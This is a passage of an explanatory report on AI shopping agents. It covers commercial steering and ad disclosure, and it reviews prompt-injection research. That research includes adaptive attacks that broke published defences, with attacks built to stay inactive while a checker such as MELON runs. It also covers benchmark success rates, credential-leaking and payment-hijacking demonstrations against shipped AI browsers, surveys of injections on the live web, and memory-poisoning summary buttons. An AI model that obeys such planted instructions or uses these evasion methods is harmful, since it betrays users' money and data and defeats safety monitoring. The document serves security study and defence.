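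A company can also steer a purchase through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) studies this with simulated shoppers. An agent that asks whether the user is a light sleeper, but not how much they want to spend on filters, favours a quiet purifier with expensive filters. The paper also summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which a chatbot that promoted randomly chosen e-books got far more people to pick them than ordinary search placement did. When people could swap their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant sign that those in the chatbot group valued their books less, so by that measure the steering did not clearly leave buyers worse off.

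### Checked facts and readable labels

One remedy is to give agents facts that sellers do not control. A laboratory could measure a purifier's noise and cleaning power, and the shop could refuse any listing that omits the price of filters and check that price itself. Somebody would have to pay for this work. Publishing product data in a structured format, as Forter advises shops to do, is not enough by itself, because a seller could still enter a false filter price.

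Another remedy is a machine-readable label for paid items. Web links have had such labels for years. Google lets sites buy and sell links as long as the page's code marks them as sponsored or as links that search engines should not count toward ranking. Agents increasingly get information from other sources too, such as tools that return search results directly to the model. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services.

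Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) surveyed these tools in November for *Ads for Agents*. They found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of 101,363 open servers, although they could not inspect servers behind a login. The advertisements were often hard to recognise. Only 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Some servers adapted the advertisements to the user's query, for instance when the query showed an intention to buy, but each tool's disclosures stayed the same.

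Existing law is written for people who see an advertisement next to its label. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires clear and conspicuous disclosure, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to show that something is an advertisement, who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. When a model reads an advertisement through a tool, the label is only more text in its context, and the model may leave it out of its answer.

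Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose a standard field for each paid item. The tool's operator would have to fill it in, and the maker of the agent's software would have to show it to the user regardless of what the model wrote. Operators insert most of the advertisements whose origin the researchers could trace, so a rule for advertising networks alone would miss most of them. The scheme depends on honest operators, though the researchers suggest checking their declarations against the links they return. Even if operators filled in the field honestly, it would not stop sellers from using persuasive wording such as "whisper-quiet" in unpaid listings.

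### Rules against manipulating AI answers

Search engines can punish sellers who try to manipulate results. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified, without adding new rules, that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers in its search results (PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026)). Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from the results if the site tries to manipulate those answers, for instance with hidden text or a page that shows search engines different content than it shows people. Website owners are responsible for complying, and Google has to detect those who don't.

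These rules work best against the crudest methods. Google treats text placed off-screen to manipulate search engines as spam, but allows hidden text that helps people who use screen readers. The hidden labels that Nitu and colleagues recommend to advertisers could count as either, depending on why the site added them. A visible, flattering description is even harder to call spam, because product descriptions are meant to persuade. The rules also apply only to Google's search results, so an agent that goes straight to a shop's website gets whatever protection the shop provides.

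### What consumer law can reach

Consumer law could put duties on both sellers and agent makers. In the United States, the FTC Act forbids deceptive advertising, including rankings that look objective but secretly depend on payment. Wu and colleagues give the example of a 2020 FTC complaint against LendEDU, a site that compares financial products. An agent maker that secretly ranked purifiers by commission would presumably face a similar complaint. Wu and colleagues would also hold websites that deploy chatbots responsible for how the chatbots behave, not only the companies that build the models.

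The law is less suited to dealing with selective emphasis. According to Zac and Gal, it has traditionally focused on false claims, omissions and identifiable advertisements, whereas a chatbot can influence people by showing some products first or describing them more warmly. They think existing rules on unfair practices could be interpreted to cover some of this. They also want legislators to consider giving AI intermediaries a duty, like a financial adviser's, to put users' interests ahead of those of advertisers or platforms. That duty would directly address the agent maker's conflict of interest, but enforcing it would require proof that the agent favoured a product for the wrong reason. In Zac and Gal's study, a neutral language model detected manipulative framing with moderate accuracy, so regulators might be able to automate part of the search for it.

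None of these duties would reliably protect purifier A, because an agent maker could act entirely in the user's interest and still believe the seller of purifier B.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Users also need to be able to shop with their own agent. If shops could exclude outside agents, customers who wanted help would have to rely on the shop's own assistant, such as Amazon's Rufus, whose maker profits from every sale.

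Amazon has tried to keep Perplexity's Comet out of its customers' accounts. *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the public dispute began in November 2025. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred Comet's assistant from those accounts, but a federal appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the ruling. The federal computer hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's own machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions back, while Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges therefore concluded that the user is the person accessing Amazon and the assistant is a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same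 reason.

The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

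The ruling lifted a temporary ban, and the case went back to the lower court. It did not establish a right to bring an agent into any shop. The reasoning depends on Comet running on the user's machine, so a court might decide differently about an agent that opens the shop's pages from its maker's servers. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. The ruling also does not ensure that an outside agent serves the user's interests, since its maker may earn commissions too.

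### Could an agent learn to be a careful buyer?

Critics of this view can reply that people have always dealt with sellers who exaggerate. Careful buyers consider who is making a claim and what that person stands to gain, and they compare the claim with what they already know. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research showing that people are good at tracking which informants are accurate, and that this skill appears early in childhood. Developers could train agents to judge sources in the same way. Agents may even have some advantages over human buyers, since they can read 400 reviews and compare ten listings line by line without getting bored.

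The evidence so far is mixed. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take a speaker's motives into account. In controlled tests, the correlation between the models' judgements and the expected ones was above 0.9, according to a summary by AI Paper Notes. On real sponsored content from YouTube, it fell below 0.2, and prompting raised it only to 0.31. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models and found that reasoning changed which kinds of nudge worked on agents but did not make them immune.

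Newer models may well be better at this, but suspicion alone is not enough to pick the right purifier. If the agent learns that sellers exaggerate and takes a point off every claim about quietness, purifier A falls from 4 to 3 and purifier B from 5 to 4, so B still scores higher. The agent needs to know which seller exaggerates, and it cannot learn that from the two listings alone.

An agent maker with millions of users could find out, however, by recording which purifiers people returned or complained about. Its agents could then trust those sellers less. Sellers who exaggerated would lose later sales, much as a local shop would lose its regular customers. This is probably the best way to defend the reply, although it works only for faults that buyers notice. A user can hear a noisy fan but may never know how well the machine cleaned the air. Dishonest sellers can also start again under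 a new name. The agent maker must also be willing to downgrade a seller who pays it a commission.

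## Whether low attack rates in tests hold against determined attackers

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 with both of Anthropic's safeguard layers withstood all 1,290 attempted injections in a browser test. A developer who trusts layered safeguards will see this as good evidence that successful attacks are becoming rare. Someone who thinks the flaw is permanent will ask how well the attackers knew the defence and how long they kept trying. The result matters less to designers of firm limits, because they plan for a model that an attacker has already fooled. Much of the disagreement stems from how researchers choose attacks and count successes.

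### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test runs every model against the same list of prewritten attacks, which makes the test easy to repeat and the scores easy to compare. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the target responds to each attempt and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

Tests that use a static list of published attacks can overstate how well newer defences work. Developers can train a model on those attacks, or adjust a filter until it catches them all. The defence then scores well because it recognises those particular attacks, but differently worded ones may still get through.

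Reflection, an AI company, describes a typical static test in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It planted one fixed message in emails and other content that 11 models read while working. The message posed as the user and asked the model to do something else first. On one set of tasks, the attack succeeded between 0.0% and 43.4% of the time, depending on the model. Reflection then added a short policy to the developer's prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in such content, and the success rate for the most vulnerable model, Inkling 1T, fell to 1.1%. Reflection cautions that these figures cover a single attack, not attackers who adapt.

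A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent is incompetent. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the planted message in only 4.6% of runs on a second set of tasks, but it completed 22% of those tasks without an attack. The measured rate also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), another injection benchmark, 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent according to a language model judge, but by a simpler automatic check, the figure was 15.4%.

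### Twelve defences that had looked strong

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

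The automated attacks worked in roughly the same way. A program proposed candidate texts, scored how the defended system responded to each, kept the promising ones and produced new versions of them. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

Two of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks text so that the model can tell which parts to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reflection's policy is a similar defence, so its 1.1% attack success rate may not hold against an adaptive attacker either. Static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected commands, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

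PIGuard stopped the most attacks of the four detectors, but still let through 71%. MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent calls the same tools again, something it read must have caused the calls. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON beat it 76% of the time. Knowing its design raised that to 95%, because the attacker could write attacks that stayed inactive during the second run.

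Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are still useful against crude attacks. They also gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. They were testing whether each defence could be broken at all, not what it would cost a criminal to break it. None of the 12 defences was an information-flow design such as CaMeL or FIDES, so the results do not count against that approach.

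### What newer tests have found

Researchers have mostly moved on to testing newer models instead of rerunning the same 12 defences. Most teams keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse, which makes reruns harder. The main new test is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. Recent models had scored nearly perfectly against attacks from human competitions, so the team asked whether the problem was now solved.

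Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents try out injections, share notes and look at one another's best results. Together they get up to 320 attempts at each of 100 simulated tasks. An attack succeeds if the target makes a specific tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a health measurement while booking a tutor. The researchers chose mostly harmless actions because a model that would otherwise follow an injection might refuse a harmful action out of general caution.

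The table sets their results for the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, beside the static results for the three models that Reflection also tested.

| Target model | Success rate of Reflection's fixed attack | Tasks breached within 150 adaptive attempts | Tasks breached within 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% to 0.2% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
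| Gemini 3.6 Flash | not tested | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not tested | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not tested | 13% | 34% |

The two tests in the first three rows differ in several ways, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Reflection's attack had a harmful goal and one try per episode, while the DeepMind attacker had a harmless goal and hundreds of tries. Repetition alone can account for much of the difference, since an attacker who succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 320 attempts.

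The results also depend heavily on the attacker. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 76% of the attacks within 150 attempts when the fairly weak Gemini 3.6 Flash was attacking, but only 34% when Gemini 4 Argon was. The rate a developer publishes at release can therefore go out of date as better attackers become available, even if the model doesn't change.

But defences have also improved. When each Gemini model attacked itself, the share of tasks on which all 150 attempts failed was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for 4 Argon. Within this family, the newest defender has at least kept pace with the newest attacker, which supports the second camp. However, many companies run cheaper or older models, while an attacker can use the newest.

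Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards Google runs outside the model for their main experiment, but left them on in a smaller one, which used 80 AgentDojo tasks that Nasr and colleagues had also used. With 25 attempts per task, the adaptive attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of the 80 tasks, compared with 99 of 100 for the same model in the main experiment. The outer safeguards may be very effective, but the experiment cannot isolate their effect, because the attacker was also a weaker model with far fewer attempts, and the tasks and goals were different.

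### A competition with 464 attackers

People are still useful as attackers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in every case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a larger contest devoted to indirect prompt injection, which the security company Gray Swan organised with help from AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

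The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's systems, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded.

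Attacks succeeded against every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least, at 8.5%. The models look much weaker when results are counted by scenario. Contestants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so contestants were not running out of ideas when the contest ended.

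The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises on a weak model that anyone can download will therefore learn little about beating a strong one, while an attack that beats the strongest model is likely to work on almost all the others. One template, with small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

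Success also depends partly on chance. An attack that worked once did not always work again on the same model, although it did at least half the time for the Claude and GPT models.

### The benchmark that grew out of it

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026 and turns the results into a benchmark. The first version that Anthropic reported, in July, had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. The benchmark estimates how likely an attacker is to succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

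Within 15 attempts, the figure was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. The lowest figure for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, were at 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

In September, Anthropic reported results from an enlarged version of the test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Its new model, Fable 5.1, had an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. The best result from another company was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. But the rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, and the rate for Fable 5 rose to 6.5% from the 2.8% given in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The most likely reason is that the added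 attacks came from more recent competitions.

This benchmark is demanding but static. Models that contestants have attacked directly usually do worse on it, because contestants tailored many of the attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the attackers had not practised on any of the models scored. Practice can make a large difference. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best score on the benchmark of any model from outside Anthropic, yet the DeepMind attacker, which could practise on it, breached 69% of its tasks within 150 attempts.

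Even tests with the same name can be hard to compare. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, found a way past Opus 5 in 13 of 40 coding scenarios in July and in 27 of 40 in September. Anthropic does not explain the difference. In the September test, a separate safety classifier could hand some requests to the much weaker Opus 4.8, which may be part of the reason.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

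1 − (1 − p)^k.

A single attempt against GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on the July benchmark. If each attempt had that same independent chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the 20.0% that Gray Swan measured. The gap was larger in an older Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

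| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured figures are lower because a model can be quite easy to attack in some scenarios and very hard in others, where extra attempts achieve little. For example, suppose attacks on GPT 5.6 Sol never succeeded in 78% of scenarios but succeeded on 14% of attempts in the remaining 22%. The average success rate for one attempt would be about 3.1%, and attackers would succeed at least once within 15 attempts in about 20% of scenarios, which is close to what Gray Swan found.

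Because of this clustering, a user whose agent works only in scenarios that are hard to attack faces less risk than the average suggests. But anyone who relies on the average can underestimate the risk, because attackers don't choose scenarios at random. In this example, an attacker who had worked out where the model was weak would succeed on 14% of attempts, more than four times the published rate.

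### How much a zero establishes

The true success rate of an attack can be above zero even if no attempt succeeds in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often use the value of p that makes this chance 5%, roughly 3 ÷ n, as an upper limit. For Anthropic's 1,290 browser attempts, the limit is about 0.23%.

However, those attempts came from only 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. If attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together, ten provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, where all ten always have the same outcome, the effective sample size is 129 and the limit rises to about 2.3%.

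The results for Opus 5 without safeguards suggest that the higher limit is closer to the truth. About 48 attempts succeeded in that test. Independent successes would have been spread over about 40 environments, but these occurred in only 11, where more than four in ten attempts worked. Both limits also rely on treating the test attacks as a random sample of the attacks that agents will meet in use. Nobody can draw such a sample in advance, because many of those attacks do not exist yet.

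### A million hostile pages

Suppose agents visit hostile pages a million times and face attacks as good as those in the July benchmark. About 31,000 visits would end in a successful attack at GPT 5.6 Sol's rate for one attempt, and about 2,000 at Opus 5's. A zero in the browser test is compatible with anywhere from no successful attacks to about 2,300 per million visits, or about 23,000 on the more cautious reading.

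But these figures assume that attackers publish every attack they write, whether or not it works. A determined attacker would test attacks privately and publish only one that worked. The risk then depends on how often a proven attack works again, which was at least half the time for the Claude and GPT models in the competition. At that rate, a million visits would produce at least 500,000 successes, even against a model whose published attack success rate was 0.5%.

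That calculation is a worst case, because the competition reran each attack in the same scenario, whereas real users give their agents different tasks and the developer may notice the attack and block it. Still, the calculation shows that the success rate per attempt mostly measures how much work it takes to find an attack, and only indirectly how much harm the attack does afterwards. A rate of 0.5% means about 200 attempts per success on average. That would be tedious by hand, but the DeepMind attacker automatically made up to 320 attempts per task.

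### Whether testers or criminals have it easier

Anthropic regards its adaptive tests as harsher than real life, partly because Shade can practise on the scenarios. A criminal also usually does not know exactly how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues also made attacks easier in their competition by letting contestants see the conversation in which their text would appear, telling them the exact action to aim for, and asking companies to turn off their outer filters. They regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks that have to work in a single turn.

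This point has some merit. The hidden command in the purifier review has to work on whichever shopping agent reads it, in the middle of a conversation the thief can't see. The thief may not know whether the agent can open the order history.

An attacker can learn much about how a shopping agent responds to attacks by subscribing to it. They can post a review containing an attack and watch what their own agent does, as often as they like. These tests harm nobody, so no victim complains, and the agent's maker would have to recognise the attacks in the attacker's own traffic. The attacker's agent has the same model and safeguards as the victim's. It lacks the victim's history and settings, but an attack on a common task, such as comparing two purifiers, may not need them.

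Real attackers also have more time than the few weeks a contest lasts, and can wait until a developer releases a weaker model or changes a safeguard. They can spread an attack over several pages or messages, which the competition did not allow. Stolen accounts may also be worth far more than a share of $40,000, so criminals may put in more effort than the contestants did. But most criminals look for easy targets, and they may go back to defrauding people directly if an agent takes hundreds of attempts to fool.

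Given enough attempts, strong attackers have found a way past every model in these adaptive tests, so a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks does not guarantee safety against someone who keeps trying. The evidence on complete products is less conclusive, because most of the strongest attacks were run without the outer safeguards. Even the ordinary version of Shade got past Anthropic's input probes in 5 to 20 of the 40 coding scenarios in September, depending on the model, but it did not face the action classifier.

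Gray Swan has since organised a three-week public bug bounty in which people attack agents as companies ship them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, several leading developers are sponsoring it and the prizes are large. The report calls it the most realistic test of its kind so far but gives no results. Those results would be better evidence about layered safeguards than another test in which no attack from a fixed list succeeds, especially if Gray Swan also measures how often a successful attack works on a second user.

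## What has been found in shipped browsers and on the live web

In 2026, several groups of security researchers demonstrated attacks on AI agents in shipped browsers, while others searched the live web for text written to steer AI systems. The demonstrations show that an attack can work on a real product, but not how often it works or whether any criminal uses it. When researchers find hostile text on a public page, they know that someone is trying to steer AI systems, but they can't tell from the text whether any agent obeyed it. Establishing harm would require a confirmed case in which a page steered a person's agent and the person lost money or data as a result.

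### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026 to find out what an attacker could do after an injection succeeded, and in particular whether one site could use the agent to get at another site's data. They built test pages, some of which displayed part of another site in a frame, as pages with advertisements often do, and asked each agent to summarise the pages or type into them.

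In four of the browsers, the agent could both read the framed site and type into a page: ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. An attacker could therefore inject a command to copy text from one site into a form on the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full attack on Atlas, in both directions. An attack from inside the frame is more worrying because an advertisement on an email site could steal text from the user's emails. The reverse attack, in which a hostile page frames a sensitive one, is harder on today's web because many sensitive sites block framing.

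On the other three browsers, the researchers showed only that the theft would be possible if an injection worked. To simulate an injection, they asked the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas did so, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. The researchers did not try anything more sophisticated.

The tests also revealed problems that do not depend on frames. Atlas and Claude could read a password that the browser displayed as dots. Claude could run its own code inside any page. Comet mixed facts from different test sites in its memory and later listed all the animals that a fictional Alice liked. A false statement on one site could therefore appear in an answer about another, without any injected command. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not read frames or type into pages, which made them safer but much less useful.

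The researchers gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice. According to the University of Washington, Google, Microsoft and Brave had useful exchanges with them, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and the makers of Firefox did not respond. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers had no complete injection attack, which is a fair description of the study. But declining the report for that reason leaves the model's resistance to injection as the only barrier between two sites, which was the researchers' main complaint.

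### Attacks on products from June to September

Later demonstrations included working attacks. In June the security company LayerX built a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which led agents to treat the situation as a game where the usual rules did not apply. The game then directed the agent to copy login credentials from the user's private code repository. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports that all six agents LayerX tested sent the credentials to the attacker, and that none flagged this as a breach of its rules. LayerX used a harmless file in place of real credentials.

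According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted fix for its Claude extension failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. Three smaller companies, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, did not reply.

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs showed that hidden instructions on a page could hijack five agents as soon as they visited it. The targets were Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, and some of the companies declined to issue a patch, as Callahan reports for Forkast. Edge's agent had been unable to act on pages in the University of Washington's tests six months earlier, so either Microsoft had since given it more powers or the attack did not need them.

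Two other findings from this period are weaker evidence about web content because both attacks require the user to install a malicious extension first, whereas a seller who targets agents through web content can only write on a page. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research from July in which any other extension installed in the browser could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a similar attack on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, and on Claude in Chrome.

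Zenity's demonstration came a few weeks after Anthropic reported no successes in 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 with both safeguard layers on. Both results can be right, because a demonstrator needs only one working attack and can discard any number of failures, and the Claude extension may not have had the same model and settings as the agent in Anthropic's test. Security companies also sell protection against these attacks, so they have little reason to publicise the products they could not break. Zenity's success against six out of six agents therefore does not mean that its attacks work every time, but it does show that outsiders were still finding ways into finished products in the summer of 2026.

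### Eight pages in a million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined whether anyone uses such attacks outside the laboratory. The study covered 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, about half of that month's Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles that only discussed injections.

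They found injections on 9,676 pages in the archive, or about eight in every million. An agent that read 20 random pages per task would encounter an injection in about one of every 6,000 tasks. Shopping agents may encounter more, since shopping was among the topics with higher rates even on some popular sites. Searches of two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table sorts them by apparent purpose, and some appear in more than one row.

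| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

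Most people who write these injections seem to want to keep AI systems away. Site owners placed 78% of the injections in their own content, while only 1.4% came from user contributions, the category that would include the malicious purifier review. Promotion was more than 100 times as common as attempted data theft. The injections also tend to stay up. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection at that time.

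Khodayari and Acharya tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages that contained them. Each page was presented in four formats, and the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Models that received the page's source code could often see that the text was hidden and followed it less often, although some of this apparent resistance came from pages too long for the model to process. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test cannot show what an agent with access to a shop account would have done.

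Nearly all the injections the search found openly told the model to drop its task, but the researchers had searched for exactly that kind of phrase. The search would have missed a false notice that a page is out of date, like the one in *Mind the Web*. It would also have missed a page that shows its injection only to AI agents and something harmless to the archive's crawler.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. It also began by searching for typical injection phrases, then had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and finally had people review the results. It found pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI systems away, and helpful notes asking for extra context in summaries. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked mostly like experiments by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use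 of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands. Help Net Security covered this report and one by the security company Forcepoint under the headline *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The headline is rather stronger than Google's findings, though Google does expect attacks to grow in number and skill.

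### Pages that ask agents for approval or money

A few pages were clearly made for profit. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a page it had first reported in December. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its source code contained 24 injections, hidden in various ways, that instructed any AI ad checker to approve the ad. The scammer presumably expected a human shopper to see the ad and an AI system to decide whether it could run. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in use.

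The same report describes 12 other cases from the company's monitoring. In one, hidden text told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. In others, it told them to donate, take out a paid subscription or buy running shoes. Attempts to force a transaction made up 6.2% of the total, while 28.6% aimed only to produce irrelevant output. Another 14.2% aimed to destroy data, which Unit 42 rates as critical. But its ratings reflect the intended action, not the chance of success. A hidden line that tells an AI system to delete its database gets the top rating even on a hobbyist's website, and Google considered a similar command unlikely to succeed.

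In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a more careful scheme. The attacker built a site that looked like documentation for a piece of programming software and filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help would find it. In hidden text, the attacker claimed that a $3 licence would fix a common error and gave options to pay by card or cryptocurrency. Paying for the licence looks like an ordinary step to an agent in the middle of a programming task, so the scheme is closer to the attacks in *Mind the Web* than to a direct command.

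Zscaler, another security company, built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it on the site with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the amounts requested on the site, so they may have come from earlier scams on people. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors.

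A second site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text told AI systems to rank it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. An agent is much harder to fool when it checks a claim against a known source, at least if the fake is this crude.

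These reports overlap, so adding up their cases would overcount the attackers. Both companies list the site with instructions for agents to buy running shoes. Zscaler links that site and the fake documentation to the same attacker, who had ten such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### The button that asks to be remembered

The clearest evidence of deliberate steering involves ordinary businesses. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) examined these links in email traffic and found 50 different requests, from 31 companies, that also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the best source on some subject, in future conversations. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.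 Some requests put whole passages of sales copy into the assistant's memory.

All 31 were real companies, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. It traced the practice to free software and website plugins whose makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A marketing department can install one without knowing anything about security.

Suppose the maker of purifier B publishes an article on sleeping better and adds such a button. A reader clicks it and gets a useful summary. A month later, the reader asks the same assistant to buy a purifier, and the assistant consults a memory that lists the maker as an authority on bedroom air. An input probe that inspects the shop's pages detects nothing wrong, because the hostile text came from another site a month earlier. An action classifier doesn't flag the purchase either, because it looks normal.

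Separating instructions from data would not help much either, because the request reaches the assistant as the user's own message. Even a model that perfectly tracked the source of its input would have reason to follow it. Strictly speaking, this is not indirect prompt injection, but the assistant still follows someone other than its user.

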